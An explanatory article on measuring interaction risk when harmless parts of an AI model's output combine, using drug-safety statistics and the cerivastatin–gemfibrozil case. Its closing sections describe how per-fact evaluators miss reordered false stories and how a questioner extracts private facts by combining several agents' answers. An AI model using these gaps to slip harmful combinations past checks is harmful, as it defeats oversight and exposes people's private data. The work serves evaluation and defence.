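# Measuring Non-Additive Safety Risk When Parts of an AI Model's Output Interact

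## What does it mean for parts of a model's output to interact?

The safety risk of an AI model's output is non-additive when two parts together do more or less harm than their separate risks would predict. Measuring this difference is a statistical problem that drug safety researchers have long worked on, because two medicines can injure patients far more often together than either does alone.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to clean a bathroom. The answer recommends a bleach cleaner for the mould on the tiles and, two sentences later, an ammonia-based glass cleaner for the mirror. Each recommendation is ordinary household advice, and a safety check that evaluates each sentence separately passes both. A person who follows both in a small closed room may breathe chloramines, the toxic gases that bleach and ammonia form when they mix. The Washington State Department of Health's *Dangers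 of Mixing Bleach with Cleaners* lists symptoms from coughing to chest pain and fluid in the lungs. The risk can arise even if the answer never mentions ammonia, because some glass and window cleaners contain it.

The chatbot's answer is a made-up example, but mixing cleaning products does injure people. The California Department of Public Health has tracked over 50 cases of asthma caused or worsened by improperly mixing cleaning products at work, and nearly 250 other illnesses and injuries from mixing disinfectants with other products.

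### Components, outcomes and the four cells

A *component* is a separable part of a model's output: a claim, a recommendation, an image, a code module, or a tool call (an instruction the model uses to operate other software). The two product recommendations are the components here. A *joint output* contains both components under study, and can be a single output or a set of outputs that reach the same person or system.

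The *harm outcome* is the yes-or-no event that the analyst counts. For example, the person might report breathing trouble within a day, or a reviewer might judge that anyone following the answer would mix the two products. These two outcomes will occur at very different rates, because many people who read the advice will never clean both surfaces in one session. The analyst has to choose one before looking at the data, because someone who looks first can pick whichever outcome makes the pair look most or least dangerous.

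With two components there are four possible situations, each with its own *risk*, meaning the probability of the harm outcome in that situation.

| Situation | Bleach cleaner recommended | Ammonia cleaner recommended | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | no | r00 |
| First only | yes | no | r10 |
| Second only | no | yes | r01 |
| Both | yes | yes | r11 |

*SignalDetDDI* (Gosho, Ohigashi and Maruo, 2018), a program for finding harmful drug pairs, arranges its data in the same four rows, with two drugs in place of the two recommendations. The top row, which gives the background risk when neither product is used, is easy to forget. Some people cough after cleaning bathrooms with plain soap, and an analyst who ignores that background risk will count it twice when adding the risks of the two products.

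An *interaction* is a difference between r11 and the value that a stated no-interaction rule predicts from the other three risks. Gosho and colleagues use the rule that the excess risks of the two drugs add. The same four risks can show an interaction under one rule but not another, so a claim of interaction is incomplete without a stated rule. r11 can also be lower than the rule predicts. For example, a sentence telling the reader to keep the bleach away from every other cleaner would probably make the ammonia recommendation less dangerous.

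Sentence-by-sentence checking bears on the two middle rows. It supplies no estimate of r11, however carefully the checker works.

### Where the components can sit

The definition of a joint output doesn't require both components to appear in one answer. The bleach advice may come in one turn of a conversation and the ammonia advice ten turns later. A text may recommend the bleach spray while a generated picture beside it shows a bottle of ammonia cleaner. One shopping agent may order the bleach spray and another the ammonia cleaner, so that the two products are first together in the customer's cupboard. In each case, the output is joint because the same person or system receives both parts.

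The analyst therefore has to set a time window. A few hours might be enough for cleaning fumes, but advice about two long courses of medicine could need months. Someone also needs access to both outputs. If two companies run the two shopping agents, neither company's logs contain both. The same obstacle already affects health care, where *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) names data silos as a limit on monitoring AI products across organisations after release.

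### Two neighbouring problems

Parts of a model's *input* can also interact. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, study cases in which an image and a prompt are each benign but the model's reply to the pair is harmful. The harm may be in a single sentence of the reply, so checking that sentence alone could catch it. In the bathroom question, the request is harmless and so is each of the two sentences in the reply, but the sentences are dangerous together. A four-cell comparison can be used in both cases, with the analyst switching parts of the input on and off in the first and parts of the output in the second.

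The other related problem is harm that builds up over a long relationship between a person and an AI system. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Every reply passes a standard safety evaluation, but the student's decisions and emotional dependence shift in a worrying direction. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026) raises a similar concern that output filters and monitoring for AI in health care concentrate on acute dangers, such as suicide and self-harm content, and miss slower harms that don't appear in any single response or conversation.

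In that literature, "interaction" means what happens between a person and a machine. The two subjects overlap, because Ibrahim and colleagues also call these harms compositional across conversation turns. A workable way to separate them is to ask whether an analyst can name two components and compare outputs that contain both, one or neither. Advice about bleach given on Monday and advice about ammonia given on Tuesday meet that condition, but the gradual effect of several hundred sympathetic replies does not, because the analyst has no particular pair to name.

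### Why drug safety is the model

Developers test a new drug mostly on its own, but patients then take it with whatever else they have been prescribed. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* that trials before approval generally have no more than about 3,000 participants and tend to leave out people on other medication. Yet according to a figure cited by Gosho and colleagues, about 30% of elderly patients take six or more drugs at once, which means at least fifteen pairs of drugs that could interact.

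Trials do not perfectly separate the drug being tested from other drugs. *Roles and perceived responsibilities of investigators and pharmacists* cites a Dutch study of 75 trial participants, 34 of whom had at least one clinically relevant interaction between the trial drug and something else they were taking. But a trial that includes only a few users of a second drug is far too small to measure a rare harm among them. Psaty, Furberg and colleagues, in *Potential for Conflict of Interest* (2004), therefore list drug interactions among the things that remain unknown when most drugs are approved.

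They studied cerivastatin, a cholesterol-lowering statin that Bayer launched in the United States in February 1998. Some patients also took gemfibrozil, a lipid-lowering drug from another class, the fibrates. The harm was rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of skeletal muscle that can cause kidney failure and death.

By 28 May 1998, about 100 days after the launch of cerivastatin, Bayer had six US reports of rhabdomyolysis or similar muscle injury in people taking the drug. Five of the six were also taking gemfibrozil. Psaty and colleagues calculated that if only 1.5% of cerivastatin users took gemfibrozil, the probability of such a cluster arising by chance would be about 1 in 220 million. Their calculation assumes that doctors were no more likely to report a case when both drugs were involved. In December 1999, more than eighteen months after the six reports, Bayer told doctors not to prescribe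 the two drugs together. It withdrew cerivastatin in August 2001. *Bayer decides to withdraw cholesterol lowering drug* (Charatan, 2001) reported that by then 31 people in the United States had died of severe rhabdomyolysis while taking cerivastatin, 12 of whom were also taking gemfibrozil.

Counts of reports and deaths do not give the four risks, because they leave out how many people took each drug without harm. *Incidence of hospitalized rhabdomyolysis in patients treated with lipid-lowering drugs* (2004) supplied the missing denominator. Its investigators used insurance claims from 11 US health plans to follow 252,460 patients. They sorted each patient's treatment time into single-drug and combined use, which gave rates for all four risks.

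| Treatment | Hospitalised cases per 10,000 person-years | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither drug | 0 | 0 to 0.48 |
| Cerivastatin only | 5.34 | 1.46 to 13.68 |
| Fibrate only | 2.82 | 0.58 to 8.24 |
| Cerivastatin and a fibrate | 1,035 | 389 to 2,117 |

If the two risks had been additive, the combination would have produced 5.34 + 2.82 = 8.16 cases per 10,000 person-years. The observed rate was about 127 times that, or roughly one patient in ten per year of treatment.

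The study contained only 24 cases across all drugs, so the figure of 127 is very imprecise. It is much more certain that the combination's risk exceeds the sum of the two drugs' separate risks. Adding the upper ends of the two single-drug intervals gives about 22, and the lower end of the interval for the combination is still about 18 times as high. This check is crude, and it does not rule out that patients on both drugs were sicker to begin with. A small randomised crossover study that Psaty and colleagues describe partly addresses that concern. Ten people took gemfibrozil or a placebo for three days and then a single dose of cerivastatin. Gemfibrozil raised the amount of cerivastatin in their blood so much that a 0.3 mg dose acted, on average, like a 1.7 mg dose, more than twice the highest daily dose ever approved.

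Cerivastatin also carried risk on its own. Its single-drug rate was twelve times the 0.44 per 10,000 person-years that the same study found for three other statins, and most of the deaths Charatan reported were in patients not known to be taking gemfibrozil. The bathroom example, in which two parts are completely safe alone but dangerous together, is the extreme case. The four-cell comparison works just as well when one part already carries some risk.

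### The proposal to copy drug surveillance for AI

Pharmacovigilance is the organised monitoring of drugs for harm after their release. Patients, clinicians and manufacturers report suspected reactions, regulators collect the reports in large databases, and analysts search them for drugs, and pairs of drugs, that appear with a given injury more often than expected.

Peter Embí, a physician and medical informatics specialist, has argued for *algorithmovigilance* in health care. Embí (2024) likens it to monitoring the effects of drugs and defines it as the scientific methods and activities for evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of health care algorithms. The usual reference is Embí's 2021 commentary in *JAMA Network Open*, but the Regenstrief Institute's *Algorithmovigilance* (2019) had already used the word for a panel discussion in which Embí, then the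 institute's head, took part.

Balendran and colleagues turned the idea into a programme by adapting five practices from drug safety: evaluation after approval, case reports, standard vocabularies, assessment of causes, and publication of known adverse events. Some of these practices carry over closely. To find out whether a drug caused a reaction, a doctor may stop it and later give it again. For an AI system, they suggest trying to reproduce the error and then removing parts of the system, such as scanners, preprocessing software or biased training data, to see which one was responsible. Their programme monitors the AI system as a whole, as if it were one drug. Their article does not go further and treat separate pieces of the system's output as the drugs, or look for harmful pairs among them.

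Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose that members of the public report bad experiences with an AI system to a body that pools the reports. The proposal is partly modeled on the US reporting system for vaccine reactions. To their knowledge, no such mechanism is in mainstream use for AI. Drug-interaction surveillance is established practice in medicine, but no published study appears to have applied it to logs of model outputs, so its use on pairs of output components is still only a proposal.

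### Where the analogy is loose

Unlike a drug, a component of a model's output has no fixed identity, so the analyst has to decide which wordings count as the same component. Cerivastatin is the same molecule in every tablet, and the main difficulty is that reports mix brand names with generic ones, which a lookup table can largely fix. But "Wipe the tiles with diluted bleach", "use a chlorine-based mould remover" and "disinfect with sodium hypochlorite" may count as one component or as three. The decision gets harder if one version adds "air the room well", which changes the risk without changing the product.

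How broadly the analyst defines the components can change the answer, as the statins illustrate. For atorvastatin, pravastatin or simvastatin taken with a fibrate, the incidence study found 5.98 cases per 10,000 person-years, compared with the 3.26 predicted by adding the separate rates. The confidence interval runs from 0.72 to 216, so those data cannot establish whether these statins interact with fibrates at all. Kobuchi, Sugiyama and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mining of the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System and Animal Experiments*, cite a randomised trial of 5,518 people with diabetes in which adding the fibrate fenofibrate to simvastatin did not increase muscle damage. An analyst who had defined the components as "a statin" and "a fibrate" would have averaged a very dangerous pair with several that may be fairly safe. Defining both components as "a cleaning product" would cause the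 same problem in the bathroom case. If the definitions are very narrow, each exact wording may occur too rarely for its risk to be measured.

Exposure is also less certain. A patient who fills a prescription has probably taken at least some of the tablets, whereas a log of model outputs shows only that the advice appeared on a screen. Developers can also update an AI system far more easily than a manufacturer can alter a drug, as Balendran and colleagues note, so the mix of components and their wording may change while the analyst is still collecting cases.

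## How is "riskier than the parts" put into numbers?

Whether a pair counts as riskier than its parts depends on the no-interaction rule, and researchers use several.

This example uses the bathroom advice with invented rates. Among people whose answer recommends neither product, 0.1% report breathing trouble within a day (r00). The rate is 0.3% when the answer recommends only the bleach cleaner (r10), 0.2% when it recommends only the ammonia cleaner (r01), and 2.0% when it recommends both (r11). We assume for now that the advice itself causes these differences. In real logs, *confounding*, where a third factor affects both the advice and the harm, could distort them. For instance, people with very mouldy bathrooms might receive more product recommendations and cough more regardless of the advice.

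### The interaction contrast

On its own, the bleach recommendation adds 0.2 percentage points to the background risk of 0.1%, and the ammonia recommendation adds 0.1. If these excess risks add, the pair should have a risk of 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4%. In symbols, the predicted risk is r10 + r01 − r00. We subtract the background risk, r00, once because r10 and r01 both include it.

The *interaction contrast* is the actual joint risk minus this prediction:

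r11 − r10 − r01 + r00

With the invented rates, the contrast is 2.0 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.6 percentage points. Among 100,000 people who receive both recommendations, 2,000 would have breathing trouble, compared with 400 under the additive rule. A pair is *super-additive* if its contrast is positive and *sub-additive* if it is negative.

Adding the bleach recommendation raises the risk by 0.2 points when the answer does not mention ammonia, and by 1.8 points (from 0.2% to 2.0%) when it does. The difference is again 1.6 points. Starting from the ammonia recommendation gives the same result.

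### Expressing the interaction as a multiple or a share

Absolute risks may be unavailable, for example when a developer keeps every report of harm but only a small sample of the harmless conversations. If the harm is rare, such data still give good approximations of the ratios between the risks. In the example, the bleach recommendation triples the background risk, the ammonia recommendation doubles it, and the pair multiplies it by 20. The *relative excess risk due to interaction*, or RERI, applies the contrast to these ratios: 20 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 16. This equals the contrast divided by the background risk, r00, so the interaction adds 16 times that risk.

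RERI always has the same sign as the contrast, but its size depends on the background risk. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, give an example in which the four risks are 2%, 3%, 3% and 6% for men and 1%, 2%, 2% and 5% for women. The contrast is 2 percentage points for both, but RERI is 1 for men and 2 for women, only because the women's background risk is lower. If two chatbots' users had different background rates, an analyst who ranked the chatbots by RERI could mistake that difference for a difference in interaction.

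The *attributable proportion* divides the contrast by the joint risk, which gives 1.6 / 2.0 = 0.8. This means 80% of the harm among people who receive both recommendations is beyond the additive prediction. A variant excludes the background risk by dividing by r11 − r00 instead, which gives 0.84.

The *synergy index* divides the pair's excess risk by the sum of the separate excesses: (2.0 − 0.1) / (0.2 + 0.1) = 6.3. A value of 1 means no interaction. The index suits this subject poorly because it is undefined when neither component does any harm alone, which makes the denominator zero. If one component protects people, as a safety warning should, the denominator can be negative, and a value below 1 then indicates a super-additive pair. VanderWeele and Knol advise against reporting the index unless the denominator is positive.

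### The same pair can be above one prediction and below another

The measures so far all share the additive rule. The *multiplicative ratio* uses a different one. If bleach triples the risk and ammonia doubles it, someone might expect the pair to multiply it by six, to 0.6%. The ratio divides the actual joint risk by that prediction:

r11 · r00 / (r10 · r01)

The result is 2.0 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.2) = 3.3, so the pair is also riskier than the multiplicative rule predicts. The two rules would lead to different conclusions if the joint risk were 0.5% instead of 2.0% and the other three rates stayed the same.

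| Measure | Formula | Value if no interaction | r11 = 2.0% | r11 = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction contrast | r11 − r10 − r01 + r00 | 0 | 1.6 points | 0.1 points |
| RERI | contrast / r00 | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Attributable proportion | contrast / r11 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Synergy index | (r11 − r00) / (r10 + r01 − 2·r00) | 1 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| Multiplicative ratio | r11·r00 / (r10·r01) | 1 | 3.3 | 0.83 |

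*All values come from the invented cleaning-advice rates.*

At 0.5%, the pair's joint risk is above the additive prediction of 0.4% but below the multiplicative prediction of 0.6%. When both components raise the risk, the multiplicative prediction is always higher than the additive one, by (r10 − r00)(r01 − r00) / r00, which is 0.2 percentage points here. Any joint risk between the two predictions is therefore super-additive but lower than the multiplicative rule predicts.

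VanderWeele and Knol show the same reversal in real data on lung cancer.

| | No asbestos exposure | Asbestos exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | 0.11% | 0.67% |
| Smoker | 0.95% | 4.50% |

The additive rule predicts a risk of 1.51% for smokers exposed to asbestos, and the multiplicative rule predicts 5.79%. The actual risk, 4.50%, is between the two. The contrast is 2.99 percentage points and RERI is 27.18, but the multiplicative ratio is 0.78, which is below 1. Someone could therefore truthfully report either a large positive interaction between smoking and asbestos, using the additive scale, or a negative one, using the multiplicative scale.

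So if both components affect the risk, they must interact under at least one of the two rules. VanderWeele and Knol therefore consider it uninteresting to find an interaction "on some scale", since this means only that both factors have an effect.

The multiplicative ratio is also unstable when the background risk is close to zero. The insurance-claims study of cerivastatin found no cases among people taking neither drug. Entering that zero gives a ratio of zero, as if each drug protected people from the other. Entering the upper end of the confidence interval for the background risk, 0.48 cases per 10,000 person-years, gives 33. RERI cannot be calculated when the background risk is zero. The contrast still can, at about 1,027 extra cases per 10,000 person-years, and so can the synergy index, which is the figure of 127 already given for that study. Tests of AI outputs could easily run into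 the same problem, because a few hundred answers containing neither component may well produce no harm.

### Choosing a rule

The main argument for the additive scale is that differences in risk translate directly into numbers of people harmed. Suppose the cleaning rates apply, with r11 at 0.5%, and a developer can remove the ammonia recommendation from only 100,000 answers. In answers that also recommend bleach, this lowers the risk from 0.5% to 0.3% and spares 200 people. In answers that don't, it lowers the risk from 0.2% to 0.1% and spares 100. The developer should therefore start with the answers that contain both, as the positive contrast indicates. Comparing risk ratios would instead suggest starting with the answers without bleach, because ammonia doubles the risk in those and multiplies it by only 1.7 in answers with bleach.

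Asbestos removal follows the same pattern. Exposure multiplies a non-smoker's risk by 6.1 and a smoker's by 4.7, but VanderWeele and Knol note that clearing smokers' homes first would save more lives. They also give the example of oral contraceptives, which multiply the risk of venous thrombosis by about the same factor in women with and without a clotting mutation called factor V Leiden, so there is almost no multiplicative interaction. But carriers' baseline risk is about seven times as high, so the same factor adds far more cases among them. A woman who looked only at the ratio might wrongly conclude that her mutation doesn't matter to the decision.

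The arguments for the multiplicative scale are weaker but have some merit. The scale is convenient because logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, directly produces a multiplicative interaction for odds. Ratios may also be more stable across populations. VanderWeele and Knol cite an analysis of 125 meta-analyses in which the trials' results varied significantly in 47% of cases when measured as risk differences and in 35% when measured as odds ratios, but they caution that this could reflect a difference in statistical power. If ratios do transfer better, a ratio measured on deliberately difficult test prompts might be a better guide to ordinary use than a difference measured on the same prompts, but that would need testing for AI outputs.

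Researchers seem to have chosen measures of interaction more for convenience than because of the arguments for them. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals, 61% of which assessed interaction or a closely related question. Only one reported an additive measure.

Toxicologists often use a third rule, *independent action*, which Howard and Webster (2012), in *Contrasting Theories of Interaction in Epidemiology and Toxicology*, trace to Bliss. Suppose that the background causes, the bleach advice and the ammonia advice each have a separate and independent chance of harming a person. The person stays unharmed only by escaping all three. The chance of escaping the background is 1 − r00, and the chance of escaping the background and the bleach advice is 1 − r10, so the chance of escaping the bleach advice alone is (1 − r10) / (1 − r00). Doing the same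 for ammonia and multiplying gives the predicted joint risk:

1 − (1 − r10)(1 − r01) / (1 − r00)

For the invented rates this is 0.3998%, almost the same as the additive 0.4%. Howard and Webster note that the two rules converge when risks are low, because hardly anyone would be harmed by both causes at once. The rules differ more when harm is common, as it may be when testers use hostile prompts and a *judge* (the human rater or AI model that decides whether a harm outcome occurred) marks a large share of outputs as harmful. If the risk is 10% with neither component, 40% with the first alone and 50% with the second alone, the additive rule predicts a joint risk of 80%, independent action predicts 67%, and the multiplicative rule predicts 200%, which is impossible. An observed joint risk of 75% would then be sub-additive but still higher than two independent causes could explain.

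Each of these rules adds the effects of the two factors on a different scale. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) write the choice of rule as a single regression equation in which the effects add up to some function of the risk. If the function is the risk itself, the interaction term is the contrast. The logarithm of the risk gives the multiplicative rule, and the logarithm of the chance of escaping harm gives independent action. Logistic regression uses the logarithm of the odds, so an analyst who relies on its interaction term has chosen that scale, perhaps without noticing.

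In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan use simulated data to show that the direction of an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure it. Some of the 10,000 employees in their example take part in a mentoring programme meant to stop people quitting. The logistic interaction term suggests that mentoring works better for remote staff. In percentage points, however, it works much better for on-site staff, whose quitting rate falls from 46.0% to 32.1%, while the rate for remote staff falls from 4.5% to 1.1%. Rohrer and Arslan argue that the choice of scale should depend on the decision being made. A company that wants to keep as many people as possible this year should look at the percentage points.

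The usual advice is to report both scales. Kowall, Stang and Rathmann (2025), in *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies*, note that CONSORT and STROBE, the reporting guidelines for clinical trials and observational studies, call for both absolute and relative effects. VanderWeele and Knol also recommend reporting the four risks themselves where the study design allows it. This seems the most useful practice for model outputs, because anyone with the four risks can calculate every measure in the table above. If an analyst can give only one number for a safety decision, the contrast is the best choice, because the decision is usually about how many people will be harmed.

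### Harm ratings from 1 to 5

Reviewers of AI outputs often grade harm from 1 to 5 instead of recording yes or no. Suppose they grade the bathroom answer 1 with neither product, 2 with either product alone, and 4 with both. The contrast is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, which looks super-additive.

The grades, however, only establish an order. Nobody has shown that the step from "no harm" to "minor harm" is the same size as the step from "moderate" to "serious". If the first step counts double, the five grades are scored 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the interaction disappears because the contrast becomes 5 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 0. If it counts triple, the scores are 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the contrast is −1.

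Effects that add on one scale can interact on another. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised this problem for memory experiments, where the probability of recalling a word need not rise in proportion to the amount stored in memory. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate it with a 100 km drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, so effects that add in speed interact in travel time. Wagenmakers and colleagues also found that experimental psychologists were still largely unaware of the problem 33 years after Loftus's article.

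Some interactions remain however the grades are renumbered, as long as their order is kept. Wagenmakers and colleagues explain that these are the crossover interactions, in which a component raises harm in one situation and lowers it in the other. In an invented example, an answer to someone who takes tablets for high blood pressure can include two sentences, "stop taking your current tablet" and "start taking this new one". Reviewers might grade the answer 1 with neither sentence, 4 with only the first (no treatment), 3 with only the second (a double dose) and 1 with both (an ordinary switch). Adding the first sentence raises the grade from 1 to 4 when the second is absent and lowers it from 3 to 1 when the second is present. Renumbering the grades in the same order can't make these two changes equal, because one is always a rise and the other a fall.

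A second pattern that survives rescoring is the one that motivates this subject. If reviewers grade the answer 1 with neither product, 1 with either alone and 4 with both, the contrast is positive under every scoring that puts grade 4 above grade 1. VanderWeele and Knol call this a pure interaction, because one factor has no effect unless the other is present. However, grade 1 may cover everything from harmless advice to advice with a small risk that reviewers cannot see, so the two products may not have been harmless alone.

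In the examples above, every output in a cell has the same grade. Real grades vary within a cell, and because new scores replace the individual grades before averaging, they can change which average is higher. A batch graded half 1 and half 4 averages 2.5, which is worse than a batch graded 2 throughout. If grades 1 to 5 are rescored as 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the first batch averages 3.5 and the second averages 4, so the order reverses. A crossover in average grades is therefore sure to hold under new scores only if, in each comparison that makes it up, the batch with the higher average also has at least as large a share of outputs at or above every grade.

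One remedy is to pick a threshold before looking at the data, such as grade 4, and use the share of outputs graded at or above it. That share is a risk, and its contrast is a number of outputs regardless of how the grades are labeled. The analyst loses the differences between grades on the same side of the threshold, and a different threshold may give a different answer.

### Three or more components

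Dangerous combinations can involve more than two parts. Suppose some of the bathroom answers also advise keeping the window shut so the smell doesn't reach the neighbours. The rates are again invented.

| Products recommended | Without the window advice | With the window advice |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Bleach cleaner only | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Ammonia cleaner only | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Both | 2.0% | 6.0% |

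The contrast for the two products is 1.6 points in the first column and 5.4 points in the second. The three-way contrast is the difference between them, 3.8 points. Written out with a third digit for the window advice, it has eight terms:

r111 − r110 − r101 − r011 + r100 + r010 + r001 − r000

The formula adds the risk with all three components present, subtracts the risk with each pair, adds the risk with each component alone, and subtracts the background risk.

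*Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (Katsoulis, Gomes and Bamia, 2020) derives this sum in its RERI form and distinguishes it from the *total* interaction, which is the risk with all three factors minus the sum of the background risk and the three separate excesses. In the example, that sum is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.4%, so the total interaction is 5.6 percentage points. This equals the three-way contrast of 3.8 plus the three pair contrasts measured with the third component absent: 1.6 for bleach with ammonia, and 0.1 for each of those products with the window advice.

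An analyst needs both the total interaction and the three-way contrast, because the contrast alone can mislead. Suppose a floor cleaner that also contains ammonia replaces the window advice, and the risk is 0.2% for the floor cleaner alone, 0.3% for the two ammonia products together, 2.0% for bleach with either of them and 2.2% for all three. The three-way contrast is −1.5 points because the second ammonia product adds little risk once the first is there. The combination of all three is still the most dangerous on the list, with a total interaction of 1.7 points.

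A three-way RERI can also be positive when the pairwise ones are negative. Katsoulis and colleagues examined deaths among 15,903 Greek women by whether they were obese, currently smoked and followed a Mediterranean diet poorly. All three pairs had slightly negative RERIs when the third factor was absent (−0.30, −0.23 and −0.25), but the three-way RERI was 1.98. Testing only pairs, among women without the third factor, would have suggested that these risks partly offset each other. The estimates are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the three-way RERI is 0.00 to 3.96), so the result is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a finding about diet.

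The same pattern extends to any number of components. Let S be a set of k components and r(T) the risk when exactly the components in T are present. The contrast for S is

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · r(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty one, and |S| and |T| are the numbers of components in each set. Mathematicians call this the Möbius transform of the risks. For one component it gives r10 − r00, the ordinary excess risk, and for two it gives the interaction contrast. It also works in reverse, because adding up m(T) over all subsets of S, again including the empty one, restores r(S). No information disappears, and the risk of any combination becomes a background plus contributions from single components, pairs, triples and so on.

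The drawback is that the number of risks to estimate doubles with each added component, from eight for three components to 1,024 for ten. Even for a pair, the contrast depends on what else the output contains, as the window advice showed. An analyst who reports one contrast for bleach and ammonia is therefore either averaging over the rest of the answer or holding it fixed.

### What a positive contrast implies about mechanism

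A positive contrast alone does not prove that some people come to harm only because they received both components.

Howard and Webster list the ways one person could respond. Each person either would or would not be harmed in each of the four situations, which gives sixteen types of people. Without confounding, a population's contrast is the average of its members' contrasts. A person harmed only by the pair contributes +1, and a person harmed by either product alone and also by the pair contributes −1. If each of these two types makes up 1% of readers and the products affect nobody else, the contrast is zero, even though 1% of readers are in danger only from the combination. An additive result therefore does not prove that the components act separately.

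A positive contrast can also arise without anyone of the first type. Someone who would have coughed after using an old product from the cupboard, but would be saved by either recommendation replacing it, also contributes +1. VanderWeele and Knol give conditions that deal with this possibility, again assuming no confounding. If neither component ever protects anyone, any positive contrast shows that some people come to harm with both components but not with just one. Without that assumption, the same conclusion requires r11 − r10 − r01 to be positive, which is the same as a RERI above 1. A RERI above 2 shows that some people come to harm with both components but not with one or neither.

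With the original cleaning rates, RERI is 16 and passes easily. At least 2.0 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.5% of readers are harmed when they use both products but not when they use just one. If the joint risk is 0.5%, RERI is exactly 1, and we can conclude that such readers exist only if we assume that neither recommendation protects anybody. That is a strong assumption for advice, because people who follow one suggestion often skip what they would otherwise have done.

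Even a RERI above 2 doesn't show that the components act on each other. In an example that VanderWeele and Knol take from earlier work, a disease requires two independent stages, each with a 1% chance. One exposure raises the chance of the first stage to 2%, and another raises the chance of the second to 5%. Neither exposure changes the other's effect. The four risks are 0.01%, 0.02%, 0.05% and 0.10%, which gives a RERI of 4 and a multiplicative ratio of exactly 1. The same could happen with an AI answer if one sentence made readers more likely to start cleaning at once and another made anyone who cleaned more likely to breathe in fumes. Similarly, if one generated software module switches off an input check and another switches off the backup check, an attack may succeed only when both are installed, even though the modules never exchange data.

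The dose can also produce a positive contrast. Howard and Webster describe a thought experiment, the "sham combination", in which the two agents are actually the same substance. If the harm rises faster than the dose, two portions do more than twice the harm of one, so under the additive rule the substance appears to interact with itself. Toxicologists avoid this with concentration addition, which adds the doses, adjusted for potency, before predicting the harm. Two sentences that each recommend a bleach spray could form such a pair. The positive contrast would correctly reflect the extra people harmed, but looking for a reaction between two different chemicals would be a mistake.

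Evidence about the mechanism has to come from other sources. For cerivastatin and gemfibrozil, it came from the small crossover study of drug levels in the blood.

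## What have experiments found when harmless parts are combined?

Researchers have found that AI models, and the tools that check their output, often miss the danger when individually harmless parts are combined. Few of these experiments measure all four risks in the interaction contrast. Most measure only the joint risk, r11, and rely on a filter or the design of the test to keep the separate risks near zero. Most also vary a model's input, and only a few vary parts of its output, as the bathroom example does.

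### True events in a false order

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built MontageLie, a test set of false stories made entirely of true events. They started from 1,303 correct summaries of books and television episodes, broke each summary into events and shuffled them. A language model then wrote the events up as if they had happened in the new order. In one original summary, Mike's violence comes before the breakup and before Amy's outing with John. The shuffled version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

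FactScore, one of the evaluators tested, splits a text into single facts, checks each against the source and reports the share that the source supports. The order of the facts does not affect this share, so a true summary and its shuffled version should get about the same score.

The measure is how often an evaluator would score a random correct summary above a random false one, so guessing would get 50%. FactScore averaged 50.45%. GPT-4o mini, the model that did FactScore's checking, averaged 64.23% when it read each text whole, the best result among the existing evaluators. Splitting the text into facts thus lowered the average by about 14 points.

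Reading the whole text was also far from reliable. GPT-4o mini scored 68.77% when the shuffling had reversed at least 80% of event pairs, but only 58.57% when it had reversed 5 to 15%. Zheng and colleagues' own evaluator, which also checks the order of events, averaged 65.25%. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and current models may well do better on whole texts. But a better model would not fix FactScore, because the problem is in how the score is calculated.

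In the four-cell layout, the true and false versions both belong in the bottom row because both contain all the events. The experiment has no version with only one of the events, so it doesn't measure their separate risks. An analyst who records each component only as present or absent would also treat the two stories as the same output. If order matters, the analyst has to record it as a separate factor.

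### Private facts spread over several agents

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, split private information among AI agents, each with its own table of data. In their example, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another has each customer's purchases, and a third has insurance claims. No single agent's answer reveals that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one, but someone who questions all three can work it out.

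The experiment used 119 scenarios, with Qwen3-32B as the questioner and three different models as the agents. The scenarios also included harmless conclusions that the questioner should be able to reach, so that agents could not score well by refusing everything. When the agents only reasoned step by step about each question, the questioner learned at least part of the secret in 68.9% of cases with agents running on Qwen3-32B, 65.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 29.5% with GPT-5.

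Two defences reduced the leakage. In one, each agent estimates what the questioner already knows and what they could infer from the next answer. In the other, the agents share their records of past questions and vote on whether to answer, and a single vote against is enough to block the answer.

| Model running the agents | Step-by-step reasoning only | Estimating what the questioner knows | Sharing records and voting |
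|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1 / 68.9 | 88.8 / 57.1 | 86.5 / 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1 / 65.9 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 89.9 / 69.7 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 / 63.6 | 94.2 / 61.6 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

*First figure: percentage of secrets kept. Second figure: percentage of harmless conclusions that the questioner could still reach.*

Estimating what the questioner already knew protected the most secrets of the three but blocked more harmless questions. Sharing records protected slightly fewer secrets and kept the agents more useful. This fits the idea that the danger comes from combining answers, since agents that can see one another's answers have less need to refuse on suspicion.

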